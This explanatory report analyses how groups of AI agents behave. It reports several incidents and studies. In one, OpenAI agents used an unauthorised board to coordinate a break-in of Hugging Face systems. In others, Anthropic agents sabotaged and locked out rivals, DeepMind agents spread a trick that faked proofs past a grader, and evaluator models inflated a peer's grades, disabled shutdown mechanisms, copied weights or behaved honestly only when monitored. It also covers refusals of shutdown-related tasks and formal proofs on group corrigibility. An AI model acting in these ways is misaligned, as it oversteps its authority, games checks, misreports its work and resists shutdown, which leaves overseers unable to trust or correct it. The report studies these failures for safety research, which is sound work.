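In another case, an agent proposed something riskier and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, heard nothing and went ahead. As an illustration, if each peer had checked the board at random moments, once every five minutes on average, it would have had a 12% chance of seeing the proposal in time. The board's rules treated silence as permission, even though silence after 40 seconds was almost no evidence that the others agreed.

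A veto could also protect someone outside the group. One agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and it considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person into giving access, so it asked the team to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it. A peer's objection could therefore stop an action, at least when the agent considering it had doubts and asked whether others objected. Both agents were willing to use a system they had hacked, but not to deceive a person.

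The same deference could lead an agent to set aside its own doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it recognised that its task did not cover a real company's infrastructure. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as "GO authorization" and carried on, although its peer had no power to change the limits of its task.

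Agents could also take the absence of a rule as permission. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service and noted that there were no HOLDs on them and that the board did not prohibit their use outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The agent treated everything its peers had not forbidden as allowed, whereas an engineer would treat everything the task did not authorise as off limits.

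Agents did not always comply with these requests. One agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes another complaining that a peer had ignored requests to pause and was blocking everyone's queue.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. One agent that received a signed message considered verifying the signature, apparently did not, and reported that it had acted on signed authorisation. Even a verified signature would have shown only which agent sent the message, not whether that agent had the right to authorise the action.

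### The reasons agents gave for joining

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and label the motives each agent expressed. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
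| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment. For most, the attack served a goal they already had, and about 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader. An agent that joins because it hopes to gain is not following an instruction, even if it reads the suggestion on a message board. "Hundreds of agents obeying orders" is therefore not a very good description of the recruitment hour. The agents that joined reluctantly are better evidence of deference than the size of the attack is.

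But "something they already wanted" could be only loosely related to an agent's own task. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help with their tasks and hoped to find something useful to post. Some adopted the group's aims as their own. At the Black Hat security conference, the OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace described agents with different tasks reasoning that helping the group "could save everyone time as a whole", according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). An agent that has adopted the group's aims looks for ways to contribute without needing an instruction.

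The agents did not think the attack was part of the test. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues, who checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, found that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended. Ethical doubts occasionally led an agent to limit its actions, and a few agents refused to take part, but the doubts changed little about what most agents did.

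Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another observed that there was no user to notify, and did not look for another way to report. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority. A worker in the billing example could at least have told its lead, but every concern posted on the board went to agents that were already involved.

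### Why messages from strangers carried weight

OpenAI trains its models to delegate to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised communication "started due to generalization from multi-agent training". Its researchers reviewed the training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels, and training had reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that led to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

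This is a convincing account of why agents with a problem looked for other agents, and OpenAI is best placed to know. It explains less directly why agents did what other agents asked. A subagent is right to treat a message from its lead as its task, and a model well practised in this role might treat an assignment from an unfamiliar agent the same way, especially if the wording is similar. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken the requests on the board as instructions, and that a researcher suggested collaborative training as a possible reason, but their remit did not cover it.

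Nobody has published a comparison between this model and one trained in the same way but without teamwork, which would settle the matter. OpenAI does accept that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with", and is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

Persistence also mattered. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that single agents break more rules when someone presses them to finish. The link with longer reasoning could partly be because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the board. Persistence also doesn't explain why some agents ended their own runs to help the others, since an agent determined to finish its task has a reason to protect it.

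Imitation is harder to establish. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it worked, and the agent that wrote "peers doing it" cited the others' behaviour as a justification. But nearly all of these agents ran on the same model and had read the same news, so they might well have made the same decision at the same time even if each had judged the opportunity alone. The list of motives has no category for joining because others had, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

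Selection bias affects all the other explanations. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6% of them, 1,200 agents, reached the board. They usually got there because their task was impossible and they were already looking for a way to cheat. The figure of over 90% therefore describes agents that had already started breaking the rules and had then spent at least four hours alongside others doing the same. It is weak evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same invitation. Researchers could test this by showing identical assignments to agents with solvable and impossible tasks, and by varying whether the sender claims to be a peer, a lead or a human.

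A combination of causes seems most likely. The impossible tasks gave agents a motive and determined which of them would meet. Training in teamwork made it natural for them to ask for help and to accept work. An agent in doubt had no user to ask, so a peer's GO was the only answer it could get. Of these causes, training would carry over most directly to ordinary products, because customers' agents also learn to accept tasks from other agents.

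### How far the findings reach

OpenAI was testing its models' maximum capabilities, so it left out protections that customers' agents have, including the usual system prompt, the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and the Auto-review agent. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, its standard ChatGPT setup cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. That is reassuring about hacking, but the test did not measure whether the same agents would accept harmless-looking assignments from strangers.

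OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were also not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve how well the system spots this kind of behaviour, so the monitors might have caught less in July.

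About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated, so outside researchers cannot repeat the episode. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The larger of the two sets of transcripts was selected because the agents had dealings with the board, and Sol accounts for 122 of its 1,196 transcripts, or about 10%. Sol's share of the attackers was about half that, which may mean Sol agents on the board were less inclined to join. But the 5% estimate is rough, and the Sol agents may have run at different times or with smaller budgets.

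The record of who wrote what is good, because the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. Their account of why agents acted is less reliable. The material was far too large for people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and Wijk and colleagues caught them making a number of errors. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Since Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the labels behind the table of motives in detail, and OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote word for word.

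Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up various kinds of unauthorised message boards since at least May, not just during one week in July. Wijk and colleagues add that similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

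## What agents do when peers conflict, cheat or face shutdown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had no user to notify, so they raised their doubts with each other. Other experiments from 2026 gave agents a more obvious reason to stop and ask. Another agent's instructions contradicted their own, their peers were cheating, or an honest report could lead humans to shut a peer down. A person could often settle such a matter with a short answer if the agent asked before acting on its own.

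### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the billing example, the engineer might tell one agent to rewrite the invoice service in one programming language, while a colleague who hasn't spoken to her tells another agent to use a different one. Both tasks are legitimate, but only one version can end up running. Anthropic had seen this kind of behaviour in real deployments and built an experiment around it.

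The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each copy to migrate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to a different language. The backend ran on a fourth machine. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

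Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged each other's more and more aggressively. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed a rival's processes, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Each agent was pursuing its assigned task, but an instruction to migrate a backend doesn't cover locking another agent out of the machine, so the agents did this on their own initiative.

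Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and both models left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

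The 98% figure is a poor measure of how the Mythos 5 agents behaved before the truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later gave the others their access back, and Anthropic counts these as truces. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively. If the backend had been a company's live billing service, customers could have been affected long before the truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative, and that it can act forcefully sooner.

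One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that it could revoke the other agents' access because it had full control of the machine. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the service unusable. This resembles the cost-of-waiting calculation. But in the passage Anthropic quotes, the agent compares only these two options and doesn't consider asking whoever had given the instructions.

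In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then apologised in notes or commit messages, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. The requests it describes came after the sabotage, as part of the truce. If the agents had asked a human at the first sign of another agent, they could have prevented the sabotage.

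Agents reached some truces without human involvement. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to run a tournament comparing how the application performed in each language. In one, the agent assigned to Rust suggested an objective test that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, conceded gracefully and dropped the tasks their user had given them.

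The tournament was much better than sabotage, and speed may be a sensible way to choose a language. But a company might prefer the slower language because its staff know it, and the agents had no authority to make that choice. When an episode ends in passivity, the agents that withdraw stop causing harm, but the company also gets a language it didn't choose, the one favored by whichever agent refused to give up.

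Anthropic says the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, happened because those models repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. That explanation fits the difference between models, but the experiment didn't vary anything that would test it. All three agents in an episode ran on the same model, so the results don't show how a Mythos 5 agent would fare against two agents that kept escalating. The outcome also depended on permissions, because an agent that couldn't change its rivals' accounts couldn't have locked them out, however it reasoned.

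### A cheat that spread in 27 minutes

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published in September 2026, Google DeepMind studied a group of agents instructed to cooperate, unlike the migrating agents, which had rival tasks. The researchers wanted to see how a large group collaborates and hadn't planned to test for cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

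Researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved problems. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents had the same model weights and core instructions, but each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona, and the researchers presented them to each other as peers at a scientific conference.

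The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions said that proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit. The grader was weaker than this implied. It searched for forbidden keywords, checked that the agent hadn't altered the fixed parts of the file, and ran the proof through Lean, but it didn't check whether the proof still addressed the original conjecture.

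The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the group had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta had trouble getting an answer past the grader and found a way around the fault. While doing so, it noticed a larger weakness that let it redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the wording stayed the same but the claim became trivially true. It recorded the trick in its notes as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

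In the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems, an average of one every 48 seconds. Before that, it had averaged one every 92 seconds, even though the earlier problems were presumably easier. The fake proofs spread mostly through the library, where agents looking for useful techniques found them, worked out how they functioned and copied the method.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' division of the agents into four groups:

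| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected to it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Of the roughly 38 agents that knew about the cheat, about 14 (37%) used it and the other 63% objected. That 37% is a better measure of how tempting the cheat was than the headline figure of 14%, which includes agents that never saw it and so couldn't refuse it. According to tbreak, the same four-way split appeared in independent runs, so it probably wasn't a fluke. But all the agents ran on one model, and agents on another model might divide differently.

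Prover-mu, one of the agents that switched to cheating, at first took the threat of no credit seriously. After it saw peers submit fake proofs without consequences, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another agent, prover-nu, tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" but switched after others repeatedly took its problems.

A contest rule made this worse, because the first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem permanently. An honest agent could work on a proof for half an hour and lose the problem to a trick that took seconds. These agents stood to lose by holding back, much as the billing worker with idle peers stands to lose by waiting. A human could have removed most of the pressure to cheat with one message saying that fake proofs wouldn't count.

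### Complaints that nobody read

The whistleblowers declined to cheat and also protested against the cheating. An agent called prover-beta audited the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three peers, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It filed formal complaints demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the contest was honest again.

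Prover-rho confirmed on its own machine that the cheat worked, but chose not to use it. It posted a public warning, reported the bug and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the problems were meant to test whether agents would exploit the grader. It asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Other agents suggested technical fixes, such as checking that a proof matched the original statement.

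As The Next Web notes, no one instructed these agents to police the library. But the researchers had told them that proofs must be genuine and had given them a tool for reporting bugs and grievances, so an agent that filed a complaint was using a channel its principal had provided. Auditing other agents' proofs and organising a boycott took more initiative, although both served the researchers' demand for genuine proofs.

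The agents believed that the feedback tool reached the organisers, but the researchers read the complaints only after the run, so complaining had no immediate effect. The agents also couldn't remove fake proofs from the library, formally dispute a claim or penalise a cheat, so they could only try to persuade each other.

Some of their protests may have helped the cheats. An agent that stops work in protest leaves more problems for the others, including the cheats, and a boycott puts pressure on the organisers only if they notice it. Public warnings risked spreading the cheating, since a post like Prover-rho's, which named the technique, could have taught it to an agent that had never heard of it. That hardly mattered here, because the post also said that no problems were left.

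How much a monitored channel would have helped depended on how quickly someone responded to reports. If the fake proofs came at a steady pace, pausing the run ten minutes after the cheating began would have left about 21 of the 34 problems open. An agent would have had to notice the cheat, report it and be believed within those ten minutes. A person who checked the complaints once an hour would probably have been too late to save any of the problems, but could still have cancelled the false credit and kept the fake proofs out of later work.

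Having more whistleblowers doesn't help if nobody monitors the channel they report to. If all 24 had filed a report, and a busy person had an independent 10% chance of reading each one in time, the chance of at least one being read in time would have been 92%. But when nobody checks the channel, every report fails for the same reason, and the chance is zero.

Agents that behave badly can also submit reports. Clark notes that some converts, including prover-zeta and prover-iota, submitted technical descriptions of the weakness. Prover-zeta had noted an "ethical dilemma" in its records and then cheated faster as the problems ran out. Its description could still have been useful to the organisers, but it was not evidence that prover-zeta was following the rules.

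Paglieri, the lead author, and his colleagues describe the outcome as "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". By normative capacity they mean the agents' ability to recognise a rule and stand up for it. Their description seems right for the 24 whistleblowers but is generous to the 14 agents that cheated, since they had received the same clear prohibition and broke it once it looked unenforced.

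### What open communication did

The Indian Express emphasises that agents used the same library and message board to spread the cheat and to resist it. Agents could see that the proofs were fake because everyone could read the files. The paper argues that denying agents legitimate channels only encourages them to set up hidden ones.

An incident that Clark describes supports the second part of that argument. In mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were working on a web-lookup task that let them view web pages but not post. They used their viewing access to post anyway, and left about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident, and activity fell sharply a day after the company found out.

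The DeepMind study gives less support to The Next Web's stronger claim that cutting off communication wouldn't have prevented the cheating. Prover-theta found the trick by itself, so one agent would have cheated anyway. But other agents learned the trick from the library, and without it each would have had to discover the trick separately. Holding new proofs back from the library until someone had checked them would have slowed the spread of the trick, and the agents could still have objected on the message board.

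Twenty-four DeepMind agents blew the whistle, while none of the agents in the July incident alerted a human. The DeepMind agents had a tool for complaints, which may partly explain the difference. But the two groups also ran on different models, and most of the July agents were already looking for a way to cheat. To isolate the tool's effect, an experiment would have to give the same agents the same task with and without it.

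### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

Although some agents have reported their peers' misconduct, others have concealed a peer's poor work when an honest report would have led to the peer's shutdown. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz call this "peer preservation". Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, lists seven models in their study: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

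The agent under test worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. It either evaluated another agent or managed files that included that agent's weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. If the agent under test did its job faithfully, the company would shut down the other agent or lose that agent's weights. No one instructed the agent under test to protect the other agent.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, explains the scenarios in more detail:

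| Task | What faithful work led to | How the agent could protect its peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a peer on a year of poor financial results, or score 20 of its answers | A failing grade and shutdown | Inflate the grade |
| Score the peer while able to edit a settings file | A failing grade and shutdown | Switch off the shutdown mechanism |
| Score the peer, sometimes under monitoring and sometimes not | A failing grade, after which the agent itself had to trigger the shutdown | Be honest only while monitored |
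| Move recent files off an old server, or delete files from it | The loss of the peer's weights | Copy the weights to another server |

The agent also learned how well it had worked with the peer in the past. A cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. In one version the agent came across this history in a company file, in a second the prompt also mentioned it, and in a third the agent retrieved it from its own memory.

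Kahn reports that all seven models protected their peers at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro showed all four kinds of behaviour and copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. In one trial, it changed the date on the weight file so that the file would meet the transfer rule. All seven models protected even uncooperative peers to some extent, but they protected trusted peers much more often.

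A peer's presence also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it didn't. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if the company turned Flash off.

The inflated reviews may matter most for oversight, because many teams rely on a lead to judge the workers' results. Gemini 3 Pro lifted its peer above the threshold by marking wrong answers as correct, and it invented elaborate technical reasons for doing so. A manager who read only the score would have no reason to look further. If the billing lead graded the conversion worker this way, the engineer might keep using a worker that corrupted records, believing that someone had checked it.

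Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown and explained that it considered the shutdown unethical. It argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. Such refusals also interfere with the user's decision, so the replication records them separately. But the user knows that the task hasn't been done and why, and can give it to someone else. An honest grade with an objection attached would have left the decision fully with the user.

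### How far the peer-preservation results hold up

Critics often say that the prompts in shutdown experiments push models towards the behaviour under study. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on models that schemed to avoid shutdown. The scheming almost disappeared without prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal, and companies' real prompts hardly ever contained such language.

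Song replied that her team's prompts didn't stress the goal either. That answers this criticism, but the scenarios had other features that a model might take as a cue. The agent found records of something like a friendship with a named colleague, a threat to that colleague, and an easy way to save it. Few companies give one agent a trust score for another or tell a reviewer that a low grade will end the peer's existence. The researchers list role-playing as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve peers.

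The researchers also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two agent programs that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the researchers' own software. But these tests kept the story about the peer, so they don't show what agents do in an ordinary company.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. In most scenarios, agents again protected trusted peers more than untrusted ones. The figures were less consistent, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within ten percentage points of the original results and Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points away. With 50 runs, chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about 14 points either way, so it could explain the smaller gaps but is less likely to explain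 Gemini 3 Flash's.

The original researchers then reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up and also got results that differed from their published ones. The replication suggests that Google may have altered the model behind its public interface. Whatever the cause, the 99.7% figure was measured on one model at one time and is a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, the agents protected the human and the AI peer at rates that didn't differ significantly. This test used only the version in which the agent retrieved its history from memory, and it might have missed a small difference. Still, the result counts against the idea that the agents were loyal to other AI systems in particular. They may have been reluctant to give any colleague a score that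 would harm them.

If so, the practical problem goes well beyond shutdown. A lead might soften its judgement of any agent or person it has worked well with when the stakes for them are high, and the company would get a misleading review either way.

Most of the remaining findings suggest that simple remedies may not work. More reasoning before acting increased peer preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. In a family of Qwen models, larger models tended to protect peers less, though not with every increase in size. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the transcripts, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

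The replication also examined OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. Across three stages, the combined rate of peer preservation changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1, but the mix of behaviours changed. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had largely removed peer preservation. This is one small model, and larger ones may respond to training differently.

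*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a wider doubt about what shutdown experiments measure. It discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems and could expect to be shut down partway through. When the instructions said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still avoided it in 67% of cases. When they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, the figure fell to 2%. The paper argues that the results for most of the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

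These tests concern an agent's own shutdown, but unclear priorities might also explain why agents resist a peer's. Some of the peer-preservation scenarios contained clear rules, such as the date that a file needed for transfer, but Kahn and the replication don't report a version whose prompt said that the peer's shutdown was intended and took priority. If such a sentence nearly eliminated the behaviour, as it did with Grok 4's resistance to its own shutdown, much of the behaviour would come from unclear priorities, and a company could add the sentence to its instructions.

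*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which inserts a shutdown request partway through records of agents doing ordinary work, including logs from real software developers. The agent can check a digital signature on the request to distinguish a trusted instruction from one an attacker planted. The method covers only the agent's own shutdown so far. A similar test for peers could take a record of normal teamwork and insert an instruction to stop a worker, without inventing a friendship.

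### When initiative serves the principal

| Situation | Initiative that defeated the principal's wishes | Initiative that served them | What a human could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting migrations | Sabotage and lockouts | Cleaning up and explaining the conflict | Some agents asked for help, after the damage |
| Cheating on proofs | Copying the fake proofs | Audits, warnings and suggested repairs | Everything, but only after the run |
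| A peer facing shutdown | Inflated grades and copied weights | None reported | Haiku's objections, but little from agents that acted covertly |

Rules telling agents to take less initiative might have prevented the lockouts, but they might also have discouraged prover-beta from auditing the library. Passivity doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since the 62 agents that continued with their own proofs broke no rule, but their work did nothing to stop the cheating.

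Faster answers from humans would probably help more in some of these cases than in others. The migrating agents fell behind whenever they held back, and honest mathematicians lost problems, so a prompt ruling could have removed much of the reason to act alone. The agent that graded its peer could have reported the true score and finished its own task without losing anything, so the pressure of waiting doesn't explain why it interfered. It also had little reason to ask a human, because the company's rules already required the outcome it was trying to avoid.

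Concealment therefore makes it much harder for a person to correct what an agent has done. Anthropic has studied concealment in single agents that objected to an experiment in an AI laboratory. Several models intervened without permission but disclosed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that the DeepMind whistleblowers ran on, secretly replaced part of the experiment's data with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when someone directly asked it to attest to its work.

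## Why overseeing each agent does not oversee the group

Suppose the company tests each of its four billing agents alone before letting them work together. Each agent stops when the engineer tells it to, asks before taking risks and keeps to its permissions. The company can conclude that the team will do the same only if these properties are compositional, meaning that a group has them whenever every member does.

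An agent may behave differently when it works with other agents, as those in Shen and colleagues' consultancy did. But even if every agent behaves exactly as it did in its test, the group may do something that nobody tested. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a formal proof of this. In a billing system, for example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. Together they can leak the records, which neither could do alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result, with pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system.

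These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often real teams go wrong. A company that knows which combinations of permissions are dangerous can also check for them across the whole team. As Anderson points out, monitoring agents separately can miss harm divided among them.

### Agents that wait alone but act together

An agent is corrigible if it lets its principal correct it, pause it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) asks whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. According to that paper, the only earlier work on this question, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), covered just two special cases.

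They start from a 2017 model with a single agent, which can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, but the agent is unsure what u is. The human knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is near 0, the human almost always chooses correctly, and when it is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. If its beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The agent therefore waits when it is unsure about u and expects the human to judge well. This is a narrow kind of corrigibility, since the agent waits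 for the sake of the expected result and not because the human has the right to decide.

The agents all choose at the same time. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The definition for a group uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options. The definition considers only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

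In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a small example in which two countries each have an agent that responds to cyber threats. The table lists each outcome's value to the first agent, followed by its value to the second.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

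In this example, two agents serve different countries, and each can wait or act. The payoffs are invented and build in an advantage for whoever moves first. If the other agent is off, each agent gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so it prefers to wait and is individually corrigible. Both waiting is an equilibrium, worth 6 to each. But if either agent expects the other to act, it gets 2 from waiting and 3 from acting. Both acting is therefore also an equilibrium, although each gets only 3, so the group isn't corrigible.

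In the published example, the agents are not rivals. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same company, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. The agents and the manager all want the company to profit. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and are together worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Either agent would wait if it were the only one, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, but with two agents the only equilibrium is for both to launch their campaigns without asking the manager.

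If an agent waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own campaign. By their own estimates, the agents end up with −0.10 and 0.10, but could have had 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

The result does not require agents as close to the limit as those in the example. Under the paper's conditions, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the same amount below zero. An agent that values its own campaign at between 0.3 and 0.5 would wait if it were alone.

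### What restores collective corrigibility

Whether an agent waits while its colleague acts depends on how much value its own action would add, which is the value of both actions together minus the value of the colleague's action alone. The agent waits in exactly the cases where the same agent working alone would wait for approval of an action worth that amount.

If the joint value is the sum of the separate values, an agent's marginal contribution is the same whatever its colleagues do. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of individually corrigible agents are also collectively corrigible. Two agents working for unrelated departments might nearly meet this condition, but the billing workers don't, because tests are worth little without converted records to run them on.

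Agrawal and colleagues' main negative theorem is that when values combine in some other ways, every agent can be individually corrigible while the group still has an equilibrium in which some agents don't wait. They call the additive case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. For instance, if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its action at 0.4 effectively values it at 0.55 and stops waiting. But this bonus only causes agents within 0.15 of the limit to act, so nearly independent tasks would keep much of the protection. Agrawal and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems to be approximately additive, or rewarding agents for waiting together.

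A more reliable human manager would also help. In the formal model, if the manager never made mistakes, waiting would be at least as good as acting, no matter what the other agent did. But the model assumes that waiting causes no delay. If waiting left other agents idle, an agent would have another reason to act, even with a perfect manager.

The model also assumes that agents can't communicate and that each knows what the other believes. Communication could help, since an agent that knows the other will wait has less reason to move first. The paper proves what idealised agents would do and doesn't test language models, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

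### A stop order that leaves the task running

A group can also defeat a stop order without any strategic reasoning. Suppose two conversion workers, A and B, each stop at once when the engineer tells them to. Each also follows a sensible rule for crashes, which is to take over a task if the agent responsible for it is silent for two minutes.

At 02:00 the engineer sees that A is corrupting records and stops it. A goes silent, and at 02:02 B takes over the conversion and corrupts more records. She stops B at 02:05. If A is still running and took her order to apply only to the work it was doing at the time, it resumes the conversion at 02:07, even though both agents have obeyed every order they received.

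Testing each agent separately would probably not reveal the problem. Each agent passes one test of whether it stops and another of whether it rescues work from a crashed agent. But B can't tell whether another agent crashed or the engineer stopped it. Agents also make up their own rules for taking over work. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, an agent replaced a file when its owner didn't respond before a countdown ended.

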